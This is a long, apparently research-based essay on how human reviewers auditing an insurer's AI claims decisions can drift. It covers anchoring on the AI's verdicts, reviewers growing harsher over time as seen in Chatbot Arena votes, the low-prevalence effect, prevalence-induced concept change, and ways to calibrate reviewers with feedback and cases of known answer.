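In an experiment with product reviews, Echterhoff and colleagues chose each next case with an algorithm designed to offset this influence, and agreement with the correct answers rose by 7%. An auditor should hesitate to copy the method because it gives up random order and makes the audit of one AI depend on the predictions of another.

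AI judges can have this problem too. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI judge that assessed many criticisms of the same scientific paper in a single conversation. It rated three similar criticisms as significant, with nearly identical reasoning, although experts had consistently rated them as only marginally significant. Assessing each criticism separately would probably help.

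### When anchoring becomes drift

Anchoring distorts the measured error rate, and if its strength changes from month to month, it also distorts the trend.

Suppose the insurer's AI is wrong in 5% of decisions all year. Assume for simplicity that a reviewer working alone would catch 80% of those errors and never flag a correct decision. In January, the reviewer sees the AI's decisions first and accepts a quarter of the errors they would otherwise have caught, so the audit shows an error rate of 5% × 0.8 × 0.75 = 3%. If the reviewer still accepts a quarter in June, the audit shows 3% again, which is too low, but managers rightly conclude that nothing has changed. If the reviewer has come to trust the AI more and accepts half, the audit shows 2%, and the AI's error rate seems to have fallen by a third. If the reviewer has come to trust the AI less, its error rate seems to have risen.

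Even a constant pull makes a change in the error rate look smaller than it is. If the true rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the reported rate would rise from 3% to 6%, which is 3 points instead of 5.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that a person's trust after one case predicts whether they accept the AI's next recommendation, with high trust leading them to accept wrong recommendations and low trust leading them to reject right ones. Trust could also grow when a reviewer overlooks an error, since they count it as another success for the AI. But experiments like Beck's and Nourani's lasted minutes, so they can't show how trust changes over months of auditing.

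The AI's influence on reviewers can change even if their trust in it doesn't. Time pressure strengthened that influence among the pathologists. After a storm, hurried reviewers may rely more on the AI just when the claims are hardest, which may lower the reported error rate.

### Showing, hiding or delaying the verdict

The simplest design shows the reviewer the AI's verdict from the start. The reviewer can check the AI's reasons against the file, which is less work than deciding the claim from scratch, but all the effects described above can occur.

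If the AI's verdict is hidden, the reviewer decides the claim independently and someone compares the two decisions. This prevents the AI's verdict on that case from influencing the reviewer. Lyberg and colleagues note that independent checking finds more errors but is more expensive, harder to organise and not free of errors. The insurer would have to remove refusal letters and payment records from the file, and decide how large a difference between two sums counts as a disagreement.

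Someone would also need to look at every disagreement, because the reviewer may be the one who is wrong. If the AI errs on 5% of claims and a reviewer working alone errs on 10%, most disagreements will come from the reviewer's mistakes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared independent human and AI judgements in ten datasets, mostly on medical images, online reviews and misinformation. The two disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases. Even at 22%, a second reviewer would have to check 88 files from the insurer's sample.

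Berger and colleagues accept any answer on which the first person and the AI agree, and ask a second person to decide when they disagree. The final answers were 4.45 percentage points more accurate than those of people who had the AI as an adviser, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. Those are the cases an audit is meant to find. The procedure also accepts any error that the AI and the first person share, without a second person checking it. It is therefore better suited to making decisions than to estimating how often the AI makes bad ones.

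Hiding the AI's verdict can make reviews faster. In the study of adverts, a review took a median of 2.9 minutes with the AI judge's findings hidden and 4.1 minutes with them shown, since reviewers had to respond to each finding. But one reviewer's attention seemed to fade when the findings were hidden. That reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 adverts, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last, while the time per review fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. The same person's rate had not declined this way when the findings were shown. This is one person in an exploratory analysis, but hiding the verdict might replace drift caused by seeing it with drift caused by fading attention.

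A compromise is for reviewers to judge first and see the AI's decision afterwards. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record a conclusion, the evidence for it and their confidence before the screen shows the AI's output. It leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or entrenches a wrong first judgement. Berger and colleagues' data suggest that judging first can do both. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if the AI was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if the AI was wrong.

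An audit can use this design well if it stores both verdicts. The first is better for comparing months because the reviewer gave it before seeing the AI's decision, while the second may be better for deciding the individual claim. The insurer can also track the share of verdicts that reviewers change in the AI's favour each month to measure how much seeing its decision influences them.

Reviewers can answer some questions only after seeing the AI's decision. These include whether the refusal letter cites the right clause, whether the AI's stated reasons fit the documents, and whether a decision is defensible when the reviewer would have chosen differently, for example where the AI paid $1,900 for a carpet and the reviewer would have paid $2,000. The insurer could have reviewers decide the claim without seeing the AI's decision, lock that answer, and then show them the decision and the remaining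 questions. A reviewer who has just disagreed with the outcome may read the AI's reasons less charitably, so it may be worth giving the remaining questions to someone else.

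## Do reviewers become harsher or more lenient over months?

Reviewers can become harsher or more lenient over months, and the evidence doesn't support one rule for every kind of work. Measuring the change requires people to judge the same thing repeatedly over a long period, ideally without knowing that it is the same. Few organisations collect such data, and the largest set so far came about by accident on a public website for comparing chatbots.

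### Votes on unchanged chatbots

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, get answers from two AI models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad" before learning which models they were. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only pairs of "frozen" models, meaning dated versions that the vendor had promised to leave unchanged and models published for download in a single fixed version. They left out names such as gemini-pro, which a vendor can reassign to a different model.

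"Both are bad" is the vote most like an auditor's flag. Suppose a voter accepts an answer only if its quality is at least *r*, and sees two answers of quality *q*₁ and *q*₂. The vote is "both are bad" when

max(*q*₁, *q*₂) < *r*

If the models stay the same and this vote becomes more common, voters may have become harsher, either by raising *r* or by looking more closely and noticing more flaws. The answers may also have got worse, for example because the prompts became harder.

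Chen, Zheng and Zhu gave each pair of models its own baseline and measured how votes on that pair changed over time. The share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and by 1.91 points a month in 2024 alone. In a simpler check, they compared May–October 2023 with February–August 2024 for the fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each period. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

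The direction of the trend is more certain than its speed. Voters cast 92% of the votes in 2024, and a typical vote was on a pair that people had judged over only about two months, so the estimate of the long trend combines many short, overlapping periods. Among the few pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month.

None of this shows in the site's overall figures. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though the models had improved so much that one from the last month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the first. An insurer whose AI improves while its reviewers grow stricter could see similarly flat figures and conclude that its work on the AI had achieved nothing.

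### Could something else explain the rise?

Arena's visitors write their own prompts, so a fixed pair of models is a less precise measure of drift than a fixed reference case. Chen, Zheng and Zhu therefore tested three explanations that don't involve the voters' standards.

The first possible explanation, that people asked harder questions over time, appears to account for little of the trend. The log records each prompt's language, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags that one language model assigned using the same criteria throughout. Holding these constant barely changed the trend, which was then 1.63 points a month. For easy, single-turn English prompts, it was 1.30 points a month. The trend was also positive in each of the seven most common languages.

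A vendor can also serve a frozen model differently, for example with new background instructions or a lower limit on answer length. Such changes would often alter how much the model writes. Only eight of the 40 models the researchers checked had a stable answer length, but the share still rose by 1.16 points a month on pairs of those models. It rose by 1.41 points on pairs of dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions, and by 2.12 on pairs of downloadable models.

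The third possible explanation is a change to the website. Its public code history lists 56 changes to the voting page in this period, eleven of them large. The share of "both are bad" votes kept rising between changes, by 1.03 to 2.61 points a month depending on how finely the researchers divided the period. If new layouts had caused the rise, the share should have jumped at each change and then stayed level. Jumps at the large changes were also no bigger on average than those at comparison dates when the page had changed little.

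The prompts remain the weakest point because the log doesn't contain their text. By one standard calculation, unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole trend. The figure drops to about 3 if a complete description of the prompts could predict votes much better than the researchers assumed. Harder prompts could then explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it.

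### Regular voters and newcomers

The average could also rise through a change of roster, with enthusiasts leaving and sceptics arriving.

But the same voters became harsher. Among 24,508 voters who were active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.90 points a month. Some voters happened to get the same pair again more than a month later, and their verdicts on it hardened by 2.30 points a month. (The log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office.)

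Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher. On their first recorded vote, the share rose by 1.25 points per month. They can't have learned this from voting on Arena, so they were probably already harsher when they arrived, perhaps from using better chatbots elsewhere.

Whatever raised the voters' standards worked slowly, because the quality of the models in a voter's previous comparison made almost no difference to the next vote. If the better of the two was 100 rating points stronger, the next vote was 0.11 percentage points less likely to be "both are bad". That difference is within the range of chance, and a contrast effect would have made that vote more likely.

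### Subtracting the other models' trend

If voters become harsher towards everything, it should be possible to measure the change on some models and remove it from others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried this on the eighteen frozen models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they

1. took all the pairs that did not include it,
2. estimated from those pairs how much more common "both are bad" had become in each calendar month,
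3. subtracted that month's figure from the votes on the model's own pairs, and
4. measured the trend that was left.

Before the correction, the share rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was statistically significant for seventeen of the eighteen models. Someone tracking each model separately would have concluded that seventeen unchanged products were getting worse. After the correction, the average trend was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

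Each model's correction excluded its own votes, so the result is good evidence that the models shared the drift. It is weaker evidence that the voters caused it, because harder prompts would also have affected all the models, and the subtraction would have removed that effect too. An auditor who reuses identical cases avoids this ambiguity.

### Adaptation-level theory

Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain the rise with a theory that the American psychologist Harry Helson developed in the mid-twentieth century. Its central idea is that people judge a thing by its distance from a reference point, the adaptation level, which their past experience has set. *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, a study of satisfaction with payments, puts this in a simple equation:

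*J* = *k*(*S* − *A*)

*J* is the judgement, *S* is the thing judged, *A* is the adaptation level and *k* fits the result to the scale people answer on. *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination* describes *A* in Helson's version as a weighted geometric mean of earlier experiences, with more weight on recent ones.

*bayes4psy*, a paper on statistical software for psychologists, describes a classroom-sized experiment in which people judged the weight of film canisters they could feel but not see, on a scale from "very very light" to "very very heavy". One group started with canisters of 45 to 85 grams and the other with canisters of 145 to 185 grams. Both groups then judged the same medium set. Suppose that half of a person's adaptation level comes from earlier life, at 100 grams, and half from the first set. After the light set, at a typical 65 grams, the level is √(100 × 65), or about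 81 grams. After the heavy set, at 165 grams, it is about 128 grams. A canister of 115 grams is above the first level and below the second, so it should feel heavy to the first group and light to the second.

This is also a contrast effect, but the contrast is with an average of many experiences. One more strong chatbot hardly changes that average, which would explain why Arena's voters became harsher over the year even though they did not react to the previous comparison.

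The fit is not proof, because the average quality of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line, and anything else that grew steadily during those months would fit equally well. The arrival of a new best model had no consistent effect. "Both are bad" votes rose by 5.0 points when one version of GPT-4o appeared and fell by 1.3 points when a version of GPT-4 Turbo did. The votes also cannot show whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws.

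The theory predicts that reviewers will expect more of the AI as they see its work improve, and less as they see it slowly deteriorate. Both reactions flatten the reported trend, and lower expectations could hide a real decline. Reviewers' expectations may also rise because of AI they use outside work, even if the insurer's system stays the same.

### How far the Arena result carries over

Arena's voters were volunteers who enjoyed comparing chatbots. They had no rubric or training, and nobody checked their votes. The votes date from 2023 and 2024, when much better models arrived every few months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu don't know whether standards have kept rising at the same pace.

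The share rose each month by about a tenth of its average. As an illustration of scale only, if the insurer's reviewers drifted at the same relative rate, a 5% error rate would rise by half a percentage point a month, and within four months the drift would equal the audit's 2-point margin of error. The comparison with Arena is closest for questions that call for an opinion, such as the one about photographs of water damage.

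### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

A Duke University study came closer to using a fixed reference case. Ratings rose, so the raters became more lenient if they changed at all. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, each participant saw six AI-generated ideas and one from a recent paper in their field. The idea from the paper was the same both times, but participants were not told that anything would be repeated.

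The repeated idea's rating rose by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the gain was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). The paper's title suggests a stronger result. Individual ratings were unstable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same rating twice. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points, almost half the scale, before anyone could be confident that the person's opinion had changed.

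Zhang and colleagues repeated an idea in the second round so they could separate changes in the quality of the AI's ideas from changes in how the scientists rated them. Between the two rounds, they adjusted their AI system to the scientists' first ratings and let it choose the ideas for the second round. The AI's ideas then scored 0.29 points higher, which would have looked like an improvement without the repeated idea. But each scientist's rating of the repeated idea had also changed, and when the researchers subtracted that change person by person, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points.

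That loss is not reliable either, because its confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes both no change and the original gain of 0.29. A single repeated idea per person is too noisy a measure to show whether the AI's ideas improved. An insurer that repeated only one claim would have the same problem.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports an even smaller test over a longer gap, in which one person rated some AI-generated images again after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was moderate (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and most changes were to the next score up or down. The paper suggests that the person may have become more critical and discerning with practice, but a result from one rater is very weak evidence.

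The Arena votes are therefore the only strong evidence that reviewers' judgements drift in a particular direction over months, and they come from a field where products were improving unusually fast. An insurer should be prepared for its reviewers to become harsher, but it has no good basis for subtracting a fixed amount each month to account for this.

### Drifting together or apart

Arena could show little except drift that its voters shared. Nearly 400,000 people voted, and if some grow harsher while others grow milder, their changes cancel out in the average. Those changes may not cancel out in a team of two or three reviewers.

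Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2014), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, studied how observers scored lessons taught by 458 middle-school teachers over two years. The observers used a standard scoring system, and the researchers separated changes in the teaching from changes in the observers. Observers drifted most in their first days of scoring, and they still differed in severity after nearly two years.

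Judging a classroom lesson is a looser task than judging an insurance claim, but two conclusions still seem reasonable for the insurer. A new reviewer's first verdicts are probably the least comparable with later ones, and reviewers won't necessarily come to share one standard just by doing the same job for a long time.

A reviewer's judgements can also shift suddenly. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two people labelled passages as annoying or not. After the first fifth of the work, one person labelled passages as annoying at a steady rate. The other person's rate was steady within each of two batches labelled on different days, but jumped between them, from 5.6% to 10.0% of the passages from 2026 papers. The passages were in random order, so a harder second batch is unlikely to explain the jump.

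Both people had also labelled 80 passages twice without being told that these were repeats. The second person changed two labels to "annoying" and none from "annoying", which is too few changes to confirm or rule out a jump of 4 points. Hidden repeats are a sound idea, but an audit with few flags needs many repeats.

If one of the insurer's two reviewers goes from flagging 5% of decisions to 7%, and the other goes from 5% to 3%, the overall rate stays at 5% if they split the sample evenly. The managers see a steady error rate, while the verdict on a doubtful claim increasingly depends on which reviewer gets it. If both reviewers go to 7%, they agree as often as before, but the reported error rate is 2 points too high.

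Working conditions might push a whole team the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people choose the better of two answers and a chatbot learns to produce the kind they choose. Some raters may read about violence, abuse or self-harm for weeks. The hypothesis is that sustained strain leads them to favour answers that comfort and validate immediately, before offering any advice.

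A large workforce would not solve the problem. If a share *f* of the choices comes from people under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by *δ*, the overall preference shifts by *f* × *δ*, regardless of the number of raters. With *f* at 20% and *δ* at 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 points. Shared conditions also reduce the information a large group provides. If raters work in groups of *n* and answers within each group have a correlation of *ρ*, dividing the total number of raters by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ* gives the equivalent number of independent raters. A thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, provide as much information as about 48 independent ones.

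These numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain has changed anyone's preferences during this work. They rely on reports of psychological harm among content moderators, who do a related job. Their most direct prediction is that the preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material. This remains a hypothesis because only AI companies hold the data needed to test it, but an insurer whose reviewers spend months on fatal house fires might still consider it.

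### Verdicts on one case and comparisons between two

From January to August 2024, the share of Arena votes for "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed about the same. Its trend was 0.00 points a month, and the margin of error allows for a change of up to 1.9 points either way over the whole period.

The model of the vote explains why. Voting "both are bad" depends on the threshold *r*, which the voter has to remember from one visit to the next, whereas choosing the better answer depends only on whether *q*₁ is greater than *q*₂, and both answers are on the screen. A higher threshold could still affect the result indirectly, because voters would pick a winner in fewer of the weakest pairs, but this evidently made little difference in 2024.

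In the first months of the 2023 record, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points, and it never fully recovered. Chen, Zheng and Zhu show that comparisons were steadier than absolute verdicts over less than eight months.

Comparisons may also make reviewers agree more with each other. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people who compared captions agreed more than people who scored each caption separately, and they found comparing more natural. They weren't significantly faster, partly because they had about twice as much to read. However, reviewers who agree on one occasion could still drift over months.

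The Duke scientists' ratings of the same idea moved up and down, but Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the scientists gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria.

An insurer could use this by showing reviewers two decisions on similar claims, one from March and one from April, with the dates hidden, and asking which is better. If reviewers prefer the April decision about half the time, the AI has probably not become much worse, even if the reviewers have become harsher or more lenient. The insurer would still need ordinary verdicts to estimate an error rate, because the better of two decisions may still be wrong. The method also protects only against changes in reviewers' judgement that affect both decisions equally. If reviewers come to value something new, such as a sympathetic tone in refusal letters, their comparisons will shift too.

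## What happens to reviewers when AI errors become rare?

When an AI improves, its reviewers see fewer wrong decisions, and this alone can change how they judge. Two lines of research predict opposite changes. In the low-prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In prevalence-induced concept change, people widen their idea of what they are looking for as it becomes rare, and start to flag cases they used to pass. Both changes can happen within an hour, whereas Chatbot Arena's voters became harsher over months.

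### Two directions for the criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgements, describes both changes as movements of the criterion, the amount of evidence a reviewer needs before flagging a decision. Wrong decisions show stronger evidence of error on average, but some correct ones look worse than some wrong ones. Two numbers describe the reviewer:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

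*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

*H* is the reviewer's sensitivity, *F* is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly flags, and *z* converts a share into a distance on the normal curve. *d′* measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong decisions from correct ones. The criterion, *c*, is zero for a reviewer who has no bias for or against flagging and positive for one who is reluctant to flag.

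A reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% has a *d′* of about 2.5 and a criterion of 0.4. If the insurer's AI halves its error rate from 5% to 2.5%, the reviewer can still tell correct decisions from wrong ones just as well, but the criterion may move by half a unit in either direction.

| | True error rate | Criterion | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
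| Before the improvement | 5% | 0.4 | 80% | 95% | 8.8% |
| After, same criterion | 2.5% | 0.4 | 80% | 95% | 6.9% |
| After, low-prevalence effect | 2.5% | 0.9 | 63% | 98.4% | 3.1% |
| After, concept change | 2.5% | −0.1 | 91% | 87.4% | 14.6% |

Under the low-prevalence effect, the reported error rate falls by nearly two-thirds, so the AI seems to have improved more than it did. Under concept change, the reported rate rises by two-thirds even though the AI makes half as many mistakes. Nearly all of that rise is false alarms, because correct decisions now outnumber wrong ones by 39 to 1.

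### The low-prevalence effect

Radiologists and airport baggage screeners look for things that are seldom there. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite experiments in which making a target rare raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30–40%. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition in which targets were rare (1–30% of cases) with one in which they appeared about half the time. When targets were rare, the criterion, which measures how much evidence people want before reporting a target, was higher by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large difference. There was no reliable change in *d′*, which measures how well people can tell targets from other things.

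The true effect is probably smaller than reported. Small studies reported the most extreme results, which suggests that some small studies with unremarkable results were not published, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

Searchers also have a threshold for when to stop looking. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 files may close the next one before reaching the exclusion clause that the AI misread.

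Stopping early can even be sensible for someone who wants to save time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who checks AI drafts. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to repair if the person catches it, and 600 minutes to put right later if not. The best checking time is

*V* = *κ* ln(*q* / *q*†)

where *q* is the AI's error rate, *κ* is the average time needed to find an error and *q*† is the error rate below which checking is not worth the time, here 0.85%. At an error rate of 5%, the person checks for about 9 minutes and catches 83% of the errors. At 2.5%, the person checks for about 5 minutes and catches 66%. If the insurer's reviewers worked this way and raised no false alarms, the audit would report 4.2% and then 1.7%. Once the AI's error rate fell below 0.85%, they would stop checking and the audit would report no errors at all.

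Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, so the result is not direct evidence about people. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, which similarly implies that it costs managers more to keep supervisors vigilant as the AI becomes more accurate.

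### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical research

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found the opposite shift. Students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For one group, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range, but that share then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, these students were calling in-between dots blue, though they had earlier said dots of the same colour weren't. In a second group, where the share stayed at 50%, judgements didn't change.

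Four further experiments with dots tested how robust the shift was:

- Telling students in advance that blue dots would become less common did not prevent it.
- Neither did asking them to judge the same dot the same way throughout, or adding a $10 bonus for the five most consistent students. The bonus made the shift about 30% smaller by the researchers' statistical measure, but the request without a bonus made it somewhat larger.
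- A sudden drop from 50% to 6% had about the same effect as a gradual one.
- When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer in-between dots blue.

The shift also appeared in judgements less purely visual than identifying a colour. In one experiment, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of those shown, the students began to see a threat in more of the ambiguous faces.

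The last experiment is the closest to an audit. Eighty-four students played the part of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, with no time limit. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching. An insurance reviewer makes a similar judgement when deciding whether a poor photograph justifies a refusal, although a rubric and professional training may keep the reviewer's standard steadier.

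### Why the concept widens, and when it does not

Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, review an explanation called range–frequency theory. It holds that people judge a case partly by its position between the best and worst cases they have seen, and partly by its rank among them. Suppose a doubtful decision lies halfway between the best and the worst, and that position and rank count equally. If half the recent decisions were worse, its rank is also halfway, and its perceived badness is 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. If only 5% were worse, the same decision ranks as worse than 95% of them, and its perceived badness rises to about 0.73.

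The theory also suggests a way to prevent the shift. Albrecht and Spektor cite a 2022 study in which Levari extended the range of the category that was becoming rare, so that ambiguous cases kept their relative position. This reduced or removed the shift.

Concept change doesn't always occur. Albrecht and Spektor cite body-size experiments in which it occurred in judgements of women but not of men, and suggest that social expectations may influence it. However, the later of those experiments did find a shift in young men's judgements when muscular bodies became more common. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, people's idea of mental illness widened as clear symptoms became rarer, but the effects were small.

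In 2024, Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, failed to reproduce the finding on women's body size with 201 participants, compared with 419 in the original experiment. Clearer Thinking doesn't consider this strong evidence against the effect, because the images people found most ambiguous belonged to the category that had become rare, so participants saw hardly any of them. The same could happen in an audit if a new version of the AI makes fewer doubtful decisions as well as fewer blatant mistakes, because reviewers would have less opportunity to widen their idea of an error.

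Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare. The network shifted towards the common category and recognised only 61% of the rare category's members. Favouring the common category helps a learning system minimise its errors, so they infer that concept change in people requires something more than learning from a sequence. The network was too simple to provide much evidence about AI judges built on large language models.

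### A field experiment on rare cancer cells

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied people who label medical images, commercial work with many similarities to auditing. The labellers judged whether a white blood cell was a blast cell, a possible sign of leukaemia.

They first reanalysed laboratory data from students who knew what share of the images showed blast cells but got no feedback during the main task. When the share was 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of the blast cells. Taking the majority verdict of seven students made this worse. If reviewers err independently and each catches an error with probability *p*, a majority of three catches it with probability

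*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The majority catches 90% of errors at *p* = 0.8, which is better than one reviewer, but only 35% at *p* = 0.4, which is worse. Voting strengthens whatever most people already tend to do, and here the rarity of errors had pushed most of them the same way. In the less extreme conditions, majorities made fewer errors than individuals, but their verdicts still showed the bias.

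The field experiment then ran on DiagnosUs, an app where people label images in contests for small cash prizes. The 290 participants all worked through unlabelled images, 20% of which showed blast cells. A third of the images they saw were extra ones with known answers. Participants got immediate feedback on these, and the prizes depended on their answers to them. The researchers varied whether blast cells appeared in 20% or 50% of the images with feedback, and whether each group answered yes or no or gave a probability.

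When 20% of the feedback images showed blast cells, individuals missed 35–40% of the blast cells in the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the other cells. When 50% did, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of error were more balanced. The unlabelled images had the same mix in both groups, so the feedback images alone had shifted their criterion for calling a cell a blast.

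Pooling the yes-or-no answers of nine people still left 28% of blast cells undetected in the 20% group. Averaging nine probability estimates did considerably better. A person who thinks a cell is 45% likely to be a blast cell and one who thinks it is 5% likely would both answer "no", but their probability estimates preserve the difference.

The largest improvement came from recalibration, which uses the images with known answers to correct the probabilities:

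ln[*f*/(1 − *f*)] = *α* ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] + *β*

Here *p* is the stated probability and *f* the corrected one. *β* raises or lowers all the estimates, and *α* makes them more or less extreme. Correcting each person's estimates separately raised individuals' miss rate to 58% in the 20% group. The researchers then averaged the corrected estimates and recalibrated the averages. About three-quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% showed blast cells, so recalibration moved many of these averages above 50%. The group then missed about 9% of blast cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of other cells. The researchers did not report recalibrating averages of uncorrected estimates, so it is unclear whether the individual corrections are needed.

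The study's design gives good evidence that feedback changes verdicts on other cases. It is less certain how large the effects would be in the insurer's audit, because blast cells were four times as common in the study as errors were in the audit, and identifying a cell takes less reading than reviewing a claim. Two of the six researchers are affiliated with the company that runs DiagnosUs.

### What decides the direction

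Of the possible influences on how reviewers' judgements shift, feedback has the best evidence. Caruso and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people categorised cases as one category became rare. People who got feedback after every answer raised their criterion for assigning cases to the rare category, as in the low-prevalence effect, while those who got none lowered it. In the meta-analysis, feedback after every case was also associated with larger shifts.

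Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested whether expertise changes this. The share of images showing blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, once with feedback and once without. With feedback, the criterion rose by about 0.6 units among 25 novices and about 0.3 among 21 people who worked with blood samples or had related training. Neither group's criterion changed reliably without feedback.

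People probably flag less when targets are rare because most of the mistakes they hear about are false alarms. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for fake IDs, notes that case-by-case feedback is impossible in real screening because nobody knows the right answer. An insurer's reviewers may still get partial feedback. If a manager examines every decision they flag but none that they pass, reviewers hear about their false alarms but never about the errors they missed. This could make them even more reluctant to flag than complete feedback would.

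Knowing that errors are rare can have the same effect as feedback, as it apparently did for the students who missed half of the blast cells. Telling reviewers last month's error rate may therefore influence the rate they report this month. People may also bring expectations from their work. In *Hip fracture or not?* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2023), doctors who regularly saw hip fractures missed 19.7% of them when 80% of the X-rays showed one, and 23.6% when 20% did. Other doctors and medical students missed fewer when fractures were rarer, with the rate falling from 27.9% to 24.6%. The two groups' changes differed significantly from each other, but neither change was statistically significant on its own.

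The ambiguity of the cases probably matters too. Lyu and colleagues report that concept change is robust for questions without a clear standard, such as whether a dot is blue, if people get no feedback and don't know how common the target is. Results are mixed for questions with a somewhat clearer answer, such as whether two photographs show the same person. In three studies of that question, all without feedback, the criterion moved towards flagging in two and didn't move reliably in the third. No study has systematically varied the clarity of the standard.

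Searching and classifying also seem to differ. Without feedback, classification tasks can produce concept change, while in search tasks the low-prevalence effect tends to weaken and in some experiments disappears. Insurance reviewers do both kinds of task when they search for overlooked exclusion clauses and decide whether photographs are good enough. As the AI improves, they could miss more hidden errors while flagging more doubtful decisions, and the two changes could cancel out in the total. Reporting the rate separately for each question in the rubric would make this easier to notice.

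Time pressure explains less than one might expect. Time limits made no reliable difference in the meta-analysis, although tasks with short limits were often easier in other ways. The ethics-board students and the DiagnosUs participants had no time limit, and their judgements shifted in opposite directions. A deadline could still make reviewers miss more errors by cutting their search short.

The insurer's reviewers are therefore more likely to show the low-prevalence effect if they know that errors are rare, are told mainly about their false alarms, and have to search for well-defined mistakes. They are more likely to show concept change if they get no feedback and judge doubtful cases against a vague standard.

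Reviewers can also keep a criterion after the conditions that produced it have changed. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, novices who began with feedback kept a high criterion in the next block, even though half the images showed blast cells, and did not lower it over 120 images without feedback. If the insurer's AI suddenly got worse after performing well for a long time, the reviewers might keep passing errors for some time.

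### Adding known errors to the queue

An insurer can make errors more common in the review queue by adding decisions with known answers. If 10 of the 400 sampled decisions are wrong, adding 100 decisions, half of them wrong, raises the share of errors from 2.5% to 12%, but gives reviewers a quarter more cases to review. Reviewers get feedback on the added cases, and the insurer leaves those cases out when it calculates the error rate. Epping and colleagues recommend separating the cases that measure performance, which should have the natural mix, from those that give feedback, whose mix the organisation can choose.

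A short session beforehand may work too. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe (2022) analysed an experiment in which 803 people judged pictures of skin lesions in blocks of 80. When people got feedback during a block, they flagged lesions more readily in the next block if half the lesions had been cancerous, and less readily if 20% had been. Blocks without feedback had no clear influence on the next. The effects showed no sign of fading over the following 80 pictures and persisted when people returned a day or more later. A weekly session with known cases might therefore be enough, but insurance files take minutes to read, not seconds, and the experiment doesn't show how long the effect would last over a week of such work.

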